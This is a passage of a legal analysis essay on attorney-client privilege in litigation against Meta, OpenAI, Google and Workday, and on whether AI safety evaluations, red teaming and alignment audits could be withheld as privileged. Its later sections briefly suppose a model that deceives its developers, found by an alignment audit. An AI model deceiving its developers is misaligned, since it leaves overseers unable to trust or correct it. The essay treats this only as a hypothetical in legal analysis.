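Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, to overturn Williams's orders. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes it harder for an opponent to win, so a rule against "obfuscating" liability could remove the privilege from most of what company lawyers do. For example, lawyers routinely warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" in their notes.

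The groups also said Williams had never explained how messages between researchers helped Meta mislead the public. If an accusation of fraud were enough, any plaintiff who alleged fraud could demand the defendant's legal advice. LCJ's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia* summarises another brief on Meta's side, which likewise objected that she had not identified a crime or fraud for which Meta had hired its lawyers.

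The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice thought that Williams should have held a hearing, or at least read the employees' statements. Otherwise, they argued, companies would feel pressure to reveal more about their legal advice before a judge had looked at the disputed documents. They predicted that some companies would stop asking lawyers for help and censor their own documents instead.

The criticism of the missing link to the public and the point about the employees' statements are both strong. The comparison with routine document advice is less convincing. An employee who writes "this is negligence" is giving a legal opinion he may not be qualified to give, but according to Williams, Meta's lawyers wanted to remove findings about teenagers, the researchers' own subject. The warning about self-censorship also has limited force here, because the researchers complained that the lawyers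 were doing the censoring.

On July 16, 2026, the Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before the case is over. To get one, Meta needed a record that "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The judges did not think the record met that standard. Their decision left Williams's orders in force, but it does not mean they would have ruled as she did. A later appeal under an ordinary standard could still go the other way.

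### A lawyer "with a business hat on"

The federal case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented it on behalf of 29 states, which alleged that Meta had misled the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to decide the facts herself, with a jury to advise her.

In May, before the trial, Kang again refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to the lawyers' messages about a slide deck, which kept them protected, but he ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

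Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach during the first week of the trial. The states wanted Sattizahn to testify that lawyers had pushed him to change his findings, and she refused Meta's request for a general ban on such testimony. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, even if they concern risk, and would not enforce a privilege claim for "a lawyer with a business hat on", as Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported.

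She did uphold the privilege for one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, and said she would decide on other messages one at a time. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

She added that even when a message is privileged, the change it led to may not be. If a lawyer tells a researcher in a privileged message to revise a report, and the company publishes the revised version, the message can stay secret, but the researcher can normally still tell the jury what the original said. Kang had similarly ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions of its documents.

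Meta pointed out that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in one of the Los Angeles cases. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California's state courts use a different standard from federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, where privilege depends on a communication's primary purpose. A lawyer's comment on a study could therefore be privileged in state court in Los Angeles but not in federal court in Oakland.

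### The July 2023 chat

On August 25 Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang and let the jury see the full text of a chat from July 7, 2023. MLex (2026) reported that she thought the lawyers had been giving business advice and Meta had therefore been wrong to redact parts of the chat. One of Meta's lawyers objected strongly. The chat is almost certainly Document 4, since its date, subject and wording all match.

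The participants worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram and were preparing slides for its head, Adam Mosseri, and its head of product, Max Eulenstein. While they talked, a company lawyer began to edit the slides, and at least five more lawyers joined her. One employee wrote, "Shoot, she's tearing apart some of our strongest slides."

The lawyers had removed figures showing that teenagers on Instagram saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. The lawyers also replaced "worried" with "care deeply" in a line about how teenagers and parents felt about social media.

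Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". Meagan Palatino, another member of the team, guessed that the lawyers did not want a written record of what leaders had seen, because those leaders might have to testify. She then pasted a lawyer's instruction to get the deck "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam".

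In court, Fogu said his team had made sure that anything the lawyers cut from the beginning of the deck appeared later in it. He added that the meetings with Mosseri had led Instagram to launch Teen Accounts, a set of protections for young users, in 2024. Mosseri said he had not known about the chat and had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information.

If Fogu is right, the executives could still see the figures, and the lawyers' edits did less damage than the chat suggests. He had worked at Meta for 11 years and resisted many of the states' questions, so his word alone is not strong evidence. But the plaintiffs could check it by comparing the later slides, which they already had, with the earlier versions Kang had ordered Meta to produce. His answer also does not explain why the lawyers wanted to remove the figures.

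Meta had a reasonable argument for privilege because the lawyer's instruction expressly mentioned litigation risk. But the lawyers were also changing what executives would read before making product decisions. A court looking for the primary purpose has to choose between these two descriptions. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that such distinctions tend to be a "judgment call".

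Gonzalez Rogers reached the same practical result as Williams without having to find any sign of fraud. As in the tobacco cases, the simpler argument was that much of the lawyers' work was not legal advice. Plaintiffs can use this argument even when a company has kept every draft.

### The settlement

The next day, California's attorney general announced that Meta had agreed to settle. Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, put the penalties at $17 billion over ten years. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives the amount as $17.1 billion and reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal that day, after a hearing in which she also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege.

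The privilege ruling may not have caused the settlement, despite the timing. The parties probably needed more than one night to negotiate such a detailed agreement. The jury had also heard other damaging testimony, including a whistleblower's account of internal studies in which young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly.

Some of the settlement's terms may matter for future research. Meta must accept an independent auditor who has broad access to information and may speak directly to the attorneys general, so the states could learn about a safety problem without first suing Meta and fighting over its privilege log. The settlement also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. Because the case ended so soon after the ruling on the chat, an appeals court may never decide whether Gonzalez Rogers was right.

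### 73,841 documents

The four documents were a tiny part of what Meta had withheld. By March 2026 it had taken more than 73,841 documents off its privilege logs in the multidistrict litigation and handed them over, months after the deadline for gathering factual evidence. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that school districts and attorneys general called this "extremely belated" and said they would ask the judge to penalise Meta.

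The number is nearly twice the roughly 39,000 documents that the Minnesota court forced the tobacco companies to release in 1998. A company reviewing an enormous number of documents in a hurry may withhold anything with a lawyer's name on it and correct the mistakes later, so the number does not prove bad faith. But a late correction can still help the company, because the plaintiffs may already have questioned the witnesses who wrote or received the documents, and they have less time to read them before trial.

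The dispute over privilege continued after the states settled, because other plaintiffs still had claims. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims for another 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" at the company, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. They cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege in the logs. The hats may have been just an office joke, and the 73,841 documents are much better evidence that Meta claimed privilege too freely.

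## What have AI developers tried to keep confidential through lawyers?

Most public information about AI developers' privilege claims comes from copyright and antitrust lawsuits, so it concerns pirated books and search contracts more than dangerous models. But one copyright ruling also covered Slack messages about model safety and a spreadsheet that looks a lot like a test of a model's behaviour.

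### OpenAI's deleted books

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis (LibGen). The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement want to know why. If the company deleted the books because it knew it had broken the law, that would help prove wilful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per work.

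OpenAI withheld an entire Slack conversation in which ten people discussed deleting LibGen. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce most of it. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes her finding that the vast majority of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". No lawyer had done anything in the conversation except Jason Kwon, who renamed the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". OpenAI could not withhold the channel names either, because a title is not privileged unless it reveals privileged information by itself. The renaming looks bad, but a lawyer might have innocent reasons to prefer a bland title.

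OpenAI said it had created another Slack channel at its general counsel's direction, for legal advice on copyright and products. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* reports that Wang read the messages one by one, protected some and ordered the company to produce others. Evidently, a conversation is not privileged just because employees have it in a channel created for legal advice.

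### Why denying wrongdoing did not waive privilege

The October order did not decide what would happen to messages in which lawyers had actually advised on the deletion. By then OpenAI had described its reasons for the deletion in several ways, which Judge Sidney Stein later set out in *Opinion & Order* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI said about the deletion |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | It deleted the datasets "due to" their non-use |
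| January 2025 | Lawyers took part in the decision, so its witness would not explain it |
| May 2025 | The reasons were privileged, but the authors could ask about non-use |
| June 2025 | It withdrew the 2024 statements and struck out the mentions of non-use |
| July 2025 | It did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons |

On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege. She ordered it to disclose its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, along with internal references to LibGen. She reasoned that OpenAI had revealed non-use, one of the reasons it claimed were privileged, and had then made its privilege claims a "moving target".

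Stein set the order aside on February 6, 2026, which a district judge can do only if a magistrate judge's ruling is clearly wrong or contrary to law. He held that the phrase "due to non-use" revealed nothing a lawyer had said, and that OpenAI had always claimed privilege for its communications with counsel. But he also found that OpenAI's lawyers had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about unprivileged facts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that he had called the company's changes of position "not a good look" at a hearing three weeks before the ruling.

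Wang's remaining argument would have affected many more companies. OpenAI had denied infringing wilfully. She reasoned that this amounted to claiming good faith, which put the company's state of mind in dispute, and that OpenAI could not make that claim while withholding what its lawyers had told it. She had read some of the messages in private and thought they were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

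Stein held that denying bad faith is different from claiming good faith. The plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI infringed wilfully, and OpenAI can argue that they haven't without saying anything about what its employees believed. Under copyright law, a court can award more damages if the plaintiff proves wilfulness and can limit damages to $200 if the defendant proves good faith, but in some cases neither side will prove its point. A company waives privilege in this way only if it relies on its lawyers' advice to make its case, for example by having an employee testify that he thought the downloads were legal.

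To keep the privilege, OpenAI told Stein that it would not present a good-faith defence and would rely on other grounds, such as fair use. If its employees testify that they believed they were acting lawfully, the company risks losing the privilege.

Stein's distinction seems right. Without it, as OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection to Wang's order, a skilful plaintiff could get access to a company's legal files just by alleging that it had acted wilfully. But the authors must prove what OpenAI knew without the messages that Wang thought would help to show it. They do have the names of the people involved in the decision, the dates, the technical steps and recovered copies of the datasets, though they say the copies are incomplete.

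The rulings do not show that OpenAI deleted the books to get rid of evidence. A company that holds pirated books faces a real legal question about whether to keep them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another federal judge had faulted Anthropic for storing pirated books in a permanent library. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) noted that both companies got into trouble, Anthropic for keeping such books and OpenAI for deleting them.

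### Advice that came after the alleged crime

The plaintiffs also invoked the crime-fraud exception, but both judges rejected it. The alleged crime was downloading the books, and OpenAI's discussions about deleting them came later, so those discussions could not have helped the company commit the alleged crime.

Two months before Wang's November order, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson had reasoned in the same way in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors are suing Meta over pirated books. The plaintiffs said that Meta had distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material while downloading from another site, Anna's Archive. They wanted the redacted parts of an internal document dated June 27, 2024, which was after the downloading had ended. In *Discovery Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hixson held that the exception applies only when a client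 uses a lawyer's services to further a planned or continuing crime.

He also declined to look for a single primary purpose in the document, because different people had added to it for different reasons. He protected the entries that four lawyers had written, but not those of David McAneny, who was not a lawyer. McAneny had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but what he wrote after that neither gave nor asked for legal advice, because he was only carrying out a company compliance policy.

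The timing argument works well for a company accused of one completed act, but it would probably be weaker in a case about a chatbot still on the market. If the developer is misleading customers about the chatbot's safety, it may still be doing so when it consults its lawyers.

### Google's "Communicate with Care"

Google is the best-documented example of an AI developer teaching its staff to involve lawyers in ordinary business, though its case does not concern risk research. In the federal lawsuit over Google's dominance of internet search, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) describes training called "Communicate with Care", which new employees were receiving by 2015. Google taught them to add a lawyer to a sensitive email, mark it as privileged and ask for advice.

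In 2016 and again in September 2019, Google told employees to do this for "any written communication" about the contracts at the centre of the case, which helped make Google's search engine the default on phones. The 2019 instruction came six days after the government's first formal demand for information.

Some Google employees were open about why they included lawyers. One asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread and make it ACP", meaning attorney-client privileged. In July 2019, a product manager wrote to two supervisors about negotiations with the phone maker LG and added, "Kate – please advise as needed." Kate Lee, the lawyer, never replied, but Google at first withheld the whole thread, including later emails between two non-lawyers.

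Google (2022) answered that it gave employees standard advice about writing emails carefully and told them in training that marking a document privileged "does not make it so". This is legally correct, but many employees do not seem to have absorbed it. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that he had sometimes marked emails privileged just to show they were confidential.

Judge Amit Mehta called the practice "eyebrow raising" at a 2022 hearing, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. Proskauer reported that he concluded he had no inherent authority to punish this conduct, which took place before the lawsuit. But he ordered Google to re-review any emails with a silent lawyer that it had not already re-reviewed.

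The court had asked for a random sample of 210 of these roughly 21,000 emails. According to the government's later filings, quoted in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, Google dropped its claim to 26 of the sampled emails. At that rate, it would have dropped about 2,600 of the 21,000. The figure counts only the claims Google itself gave up, so some of the others may also have been invalid. Google had already released tens of thousands of other documents after the government challenged its claims.

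Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. He wrote that he was "taken aback" by how hard the company worked to keep damaging evidence out of its written records, and thought Google's employee training helped explain why the case contained so few openly anticompetitive messages. Google had also deleted many employees' chats after 24 hours, even after it knew it had to preserve evidence. He imposed no sanctions, however, because the ones the government wanted would not have changed his view of Google's liability.

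Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's separate case over Google's advertising technology, was equally critical. She wrote in April 2025 that Google's misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions, but she imposed none because she had found Google liable on other evidence. Google lost both cases but was never penalised for the privilege labels, so another company might conclude that the practice carries little risk.

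### The review of Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. The company then had the law firm WilmerHale investigate, and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development.

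Outsiders had good reason to care about the finding on safety, but the summary left out the evidence they would need to check it. A company can use its lawyers' conclusions in this way to reassure the public while disclosing very little. This still differs greatly from hiding safety research, because WilmerHale was investigating why directors had made a decision, not testing a model. The rulings for KBR and FirstEnergy suggest that a US court would protect much of the firm's work. An opponent could argue that OpenAI waived some of that protection by publishing the firm's conclusions. That argument would be stronger than the one Judge Williams rejected in Meta's case, where an executive had spoken about the company's research without revealing any legal advice.

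### Privilege claims over model safety

Wang's October 2025 order came closest to addressing safety evaluations. OpenAI had claimed privilege for a spreadsheet of prompts and its models' answers. OpenAI said employees and lawyers wrote the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together to keep the products' output within copyright law. Wang found that the spreadsheet was a business document. It had no privilege label or comments from lawyers, and two entries suggesting that someone contact in-house counsel were not enough to make it privileged.

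The privilege claim over the spreadsheet failed even though lawyers had asked for the work and it concerned a legal risk. Many safety evaluations take much the same form, with a list of prompts, the model's answers and some judgement about whether the answers are acceptable. Favro suggests labelling such a document and stating its purpose when it is created. This might help in a close case, but it would not change what the spreadsheet was for.

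OpenAI also claimed privilege for Slack messages about "model safety and training", arguing that they contained earlier legal advice. Favro reports that Wang rejected most of these redactions. In some messages, employees talked about not following legal advice but did not say what the advice was. In others, they asked whether the lawyers had answered a question but did not reveal the question. Wang protected passages that recorded the lawyers' own legal concerns. This was a copyright case, and no one asked her to decide whether a company could withhold the results of a dangerous-capability test.

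That question could easily arise in a lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which began in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that the company had rushed safety testing of the model he used. Families have also sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Plaintiffs like these would want a company's test results, and its employees' messages about those results, to prove that it knew about a danger.

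Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has already brought to light one candid record, the journal of the company's president, Greg Brockman. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in the copyright litigation too, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). A personal journal is not normally a request for legal advice, so the order offers little guidance on how courts would treat safety tests. But it shows how a record that surfaces in one lawsuit can help plaintiffs in another.

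A shortage of public rulings on safety testing would be weak evidence that developers are not sending the work through lawyers. The public usually learns of a privilege claim only after someone sues, asks for the right documents, contests an entry on the privilege log and gets a ruling. If the parties settle first, or the plaintiff does not realise what a vague entry refers to, the claim does not become public. Even the Justice Department had to challenge Google repeatedly to get emails the company had wrongly withheld, and a family suing over a chatbot would have far less money for such challenges.

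## Could AI safety evaluations be privileged?

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for abilities or tendencies that could cause harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run many of these tests before a release. Some tests score the model on a fixed set of tasks, such as the steps of a cyberattack. In red teaming, people or other AI models look for weaknesses by trying to make the model fail or behave harmfully.

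Researchers use evaluation results to retrain the model, engineers use them to design filters, and executives use them to decide whether to release the model. Several developers have also published safety policies that promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches certain scores. These are ordinary business uses, so a company would have trouble showing that it ran the tests mainly for its lawyers.

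### A plan for privileged red teaming

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out that good red teaming leaves a long paper trail. If a company finds a flaw and does not fix it, a plaintiff can use the trail to prove that the company knew. That gives companies a reason to write less down. The article proposes using legal privilege to address this problem.

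Their solution is to have lawyers run part of the red teaming. Ideally, outside counsel carries out the tests, or at least hires and closely manages the testers. The contract states that the testers are helping counsel give legal advice, and the report ties each finding to a legal risk. A team from a different vendor does the company's business testing. Only employees who have to deal with the legal risks see counsel's results. They cite Target's two-track investigation as their model.

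Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably cover testing organised in this way, though they offer "no guarantees". They think the claim of privilege is strongest for tests that concern a definite body of law, such as copyright or discrimination, and weaker for general tests of a system's performance. They warn that routinely adding lawyers to general tests may make the claim less likely to succeed. This caveat applies to much of what frontier developers test; for example, no single statute obviously covers whether a model deceives its developers.

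Eichen and colleagues also recommend disclosing nothing, or as little as possible, which is difficult for a frontier developer to do. If a company gives a regulator or the public even a summary of its results, it may waive privilege over the rest. A judge would consider why the company disclosed them, whether it released only the favourable ones, and how much detail it gave. A developer that publishes test results with each new model has already given up the option of withholding them.

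### Mobley v. Workday

Eichen and colleagues wrote before 2025 that no court had directly ruled on privilege for AI red teaming, but that is no longer quite true. In October 2025, Judge Wang rejected OpenAI's privilege claim over its spreadsheet of prompts and answers, and in May 2026 a federal court in San Francisco upheld a similar claim by Workday, which sells hiring software.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI screening discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the company's software without success. He and the other plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. They argued that privilege does not protect facts, and Workday replied that its lawyers had to curate the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel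 Beeler asked both sides for more argument on the point.

A year later she held that attorney-client privilege covered the data, the code and the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data, the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The company had also given access only to people who needed the material to give legal advice.

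Beeler thought *Upjohn* did not settle the matter, because it concerned what employees told lawyers, not data that lawyers assembled. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she relied instead on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia. Under *Suboh*, the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

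Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls it "striking" that she did not treat the test data as mere facts. He attributes the different result in OpenAI's case to the lawyers' role. Workday's lawyers had guided the technical work, while the spreadsheet in OpenAI's case showed almost no sign of its lawyers' involvement.

The plaintiffs also pointed to a public "AI Fact Sheet" in which Workday said it tested for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive privilege. The fact sheet seems more damaging to Workday's account of why it ran the tests, because a company that advertises bias testing to customers has a commercial reason to test. But Beeler accepted that account, which Workday supported with a detailed declaration from an in-house lawyer.

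Judge Rita Lin upheld the order on June 24, 2026, under the deferential standard for reviewing a magistrate judge's ruling. Her decision does not bind other courts. Neither case involved a test for dangerous capabilities, so any estimate of how a court would treat one is rough.

### A test that the company's own policy requires

Suppose a developer commits in its safety policy to test every new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the score passes a threshold. Its legal department hires the testers and receives their report so that the company can claim privilege over the results.

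The policy would hurt this claim just as the earlier contract with Mandiant hurt Capital One's, because it is written evidence that the company would have run the test anyway. Nobody has threatened to sue, so work-product protection almost certainly fails. The results must also reach the people who apply the threshold, and if the company announces that the model passed, it has published the conclusion.

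The developer's best argument comes from KBR, where the D.C. Circuit protected an investigation that regulations required. The developer could argue that counsel needed the score to advise it on whether it was keeping its public promises. But KBR concerned interviews about what employees already knew, and the executives here would need the score even if they had no lawyer. The developer probably has less than a 10% chance of successfully withholding the logs, scores or report, and only a slightly higher chance in the District of Columbia.

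A developer worried about publishing instructions for a weapon can ask the judge for a protective order instead of claiming privilege. The order would limit who may read the hazardous details, but the plaintiff's lawyers and experts could still learn how the model scored.

### A discrimination test that counsel orders

Now suppose landlords use the developer's model to screen tenants. Outside counsel, advising on housing law, decides which groups to compare and writes pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race. A separate team runs the applications through the model and reports only to counsel.

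This closely resembles *Mobley*, and a federal court in northern California would probably uphold the claim, with a chance of perhaps 65%. The odds are lower elsewhere until more judges have considered Beeler's reasoning. The company should not also count on work-product protection unless it has received a complaint or has another reason to expect a lawsuit.

The privilege claim would be much weaker if the same report also went to engineers to guide them in retraining the model, because the report would then look like quality control. The company could also lose the privilege by arguing in court that its tests showed no bias, which Houston Harbaugh considers the fastest way to waive it. The firm adds that as more laws require bias audits, plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that a company ran its tests to comply with those laws rather than to get legal advice.

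### An inquiry after a lawsuit

In the third example, a family sues because a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a relative. The developer's outside counsel hires specialists to replay the conversation, with small changes, thousands of times on the same version of the model to see how often it gives that advice.

Work-product protection suits this case well, and a ruling against OpenAI supports this. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors' lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise their clients' books and attached some of the answers to their complaint. OpenAI requested the unsuccessful attempts too. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the court refused because the prompts revealed how the lawyers had chosen to question ChatGPT, which made them opinion work product. OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them.

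Anthropic lost a similar motion in May 2025 in *Concord v. Anthropic*. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable*, music publishers had given Anthropic the 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers they relied on but had withheld the rest. Mondaq reports that the court thought Anthropic's request for all the pairs "goes too far". A developer can now cite both rulings to protect its own lawyers' tests.

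The protection weakens once a witness relies on the tests. In December 2025 the *Concord* court considered a later investigation that the publishers wanted to present as evidence. Cox and Dabdoub (2026) report in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking,’* that the publishers had to produce every prompt and output their investigators and client witnesses had used, including the failures. The court explained that a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator. Prompts that lawyers had written but no testifying witness had used stayed protected.

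If the developer's expert testified that the chatbot gave the dangerous advice in only 3 of 10,000 replays, the family could therefore demand all 10,000 and any other replays the expert had run. If no witness uses the tests, the developer has perhaps an 85% chance of successfully withholding them.

That estimate holds only if engineers carry out their own inquiry into what went wrong. If counsel's inquiry is the only one, the family can argue that any developer would have needed to investigate a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and the company's chances probably fall below half.

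### An outside audit with two uses

The last example is an alignment audit, which looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them. Outside counsel hires the auditor. The auditor's report goes to counsel, who is advising on liability, and to the committee that decides whether to release the model.

If the two purposes are equally important, the claim has some chance under the D.C. Circuit's "a primary purpose" test but probably fails where judges look for a single predominant purpose. An Australian court would probably reject it too. *FirstEnergy* helps the developer somewhat, because the Sixth Circuit held that a company can use legal advice for business decisions without losing privilege. But FirstEnergy's opponents had conceded that the company would not have investigated without the criminal case, whereas here the release committee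 was waiting for the report from the start.

*Kovel* is a further obstacle, because the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Letter Ruling* quotes decisions that limit *Kovel* to outsiders who translate, interpret or clarify what lawyer and client say to each other. An auditor who discovers that a model lies to its developers has found something the client could not have told the lawyer. The chance of withholding the whole report is perhaps 15% in most federal courts and 30% in the District of Columbia.

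Plaintiffs can also seek documents from an outside auditor. In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld an order requiring a forensic firm to comply with Waymo's subpoena, despite objections from the firm and two of the defendants. An AI auditor could likewise be subpoenaed for its working files.

### Logs, scores, reports and memos

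A court might not treat all of an evaluation's records alike. The table gives the most likely result for each, assuming the company set up the work as described.

| Evaluation | Raw logs | Scores | Report | Counsel's memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test required by company policy | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Withheld |
| Counsel's discrimination test | Probably withheld | Probably withheld | Probably withheld | Withheld |
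| Inquiry after a lawsuit | Counsel's replays withheld; the user's original chat disclosed | Withheld unless a witness relies on them | Withheld unless a witness relies on it | Withheld |
| Outside audit with two uses | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed, perhaps with legal passages blacked out | Withheld |

A plaintiff who cannot see counsel's tests may still find real examples of the same behaviour in logs of ordinary use. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Judge Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI had offered only the conversations that mentioned the plaintiffs' works. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million.

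Counsel's memo is the document most likely to be privileged in every case, but a plaintiff can still obtain any score in it that also appears in an unprotected report.

The law is less clear when a score exists only in counsel's files. Eichen and colleagues write that a plaintiff can question employees about what a model does, even if they learned it only from a privileged report. But Beeler protected the results of Workday's tests, along with the data and code. If a plaintiff asked a Workday data scientist whether the software scored older applicants lower, the company could object that an answer would reveal those results. The plaintiff would reply that the software's treatment of applicants is a fact about the product. *Upjohn* favours the plaintiff, at least if the question does not mention the lawyers' test.

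Even where an employee must answer, testimony is a poor substitute for documents. In March 2026 Wang found that Vinnie Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to testify for it, was not properly prepared, and that constant objections had frustrated the questioning. Currier (2026), in *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for ‘hazy recollections,’*, quotes an April news report that Wang had ordered a second deposition. The company's representative had failed to answer "even the simplest questions" about its efforts to stop chatbots from copying writers' work.

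### The release decision

To have a strong privilege claim, a developer has to withhold evaluation results from the engineers who need them to fix weaknesses and the executives who need them to weigh dangers. If the company circulates the results for those purposes, a judge will see them as ordinary business records.

Counsel could choose to give the executives only a legal conclusion, for example that releasing the model would create a serious risk of liability. That message would probably be privileged. However, the executives would be relying on a lawyer's reading of a technical test, and scientists who might have spotted a mistake in that reading would never see it. If the executives always followed the advice, counsel would effectively be making the release decision. Paul Rice raised a similar objection about Merck, whose lawyer could hold back journal articles.

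Oral briefings would leave fewer documents, as they do after data breaches. But they suit a simple finding better than an evaluation with thousands of transcripts, because an engineer may need to read the exact exchange that got past a filter. The people at the briefing could also have to testify about what they learned about the model's behaviour.

A narrow legal problem is easier to handle. If counsel's test finds that a model favours tenants of one race, counsel can tell the engineers which behaviour to correct. A court might protect that instruction, though not the engineers' records of how they retrained the model. This works because the legal and technical problems are nearly the same. If the test instead finds that the model sometimes deceives its developers, the engineers would have much less idea of what to change and would probably need the transcripts.

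The developer could also evaluate the model twice, once for the release decision and once for counsel. This is the most defensible option, but it would keep little confidential. If the business evaluation is thorough, a plaintiff can obtain the important results from it. If it is superficial, the company releases the model with too little information, and a judge may conclude, as in *Clark Hill*, that the lawyers' version was the only real investigation.

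A company could abuse the two tracks by having its lawyers try many tests in private and its business team then run only those the model was likely to pass. The official results could be accurate but misleading. A plaintiff could ask who chose the official tests and whether that person had seen counsel's results, but would first have to suspect that the tests had been selected this way. If the company used its lawyers to mislead customers about the model's safety, the crime-fraud exception could also apply.

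### Could an opponent repeat the test?

An opponent's ability to repeat the test would matter most for the inquiry after a lawsuit, because substantial need can overcome work-product protection but not attorney-client privilege. An AI evaluation at first seems much easier to repeat than a two-year rat study, because a plaintiff's expert with the same model and test code might finish in a day.

But the expert may not have the same model. The developer may have replaced it, although developers must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. Developers also often test for dangerous capabilities on a version that lacks the usual refusals and filters. The public cannot use that version, and a plaintiff would probably need a court order to get access to it. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the expert would have to run the test many times to get a comparable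 score. If the original study measured how much the model helped human volunteers, the expert would need new volunteers.

The *Mobley* plaintiffs have neither Workday's test code nor an easy way to build their own test. Beeler ruled that Workday did not control the data about its customers' job applicants and therefore did not have to produce it. Maatman and colleagues report that the plaintiffs had already subpoenaed some customers, and that several had told them to ask Workday.

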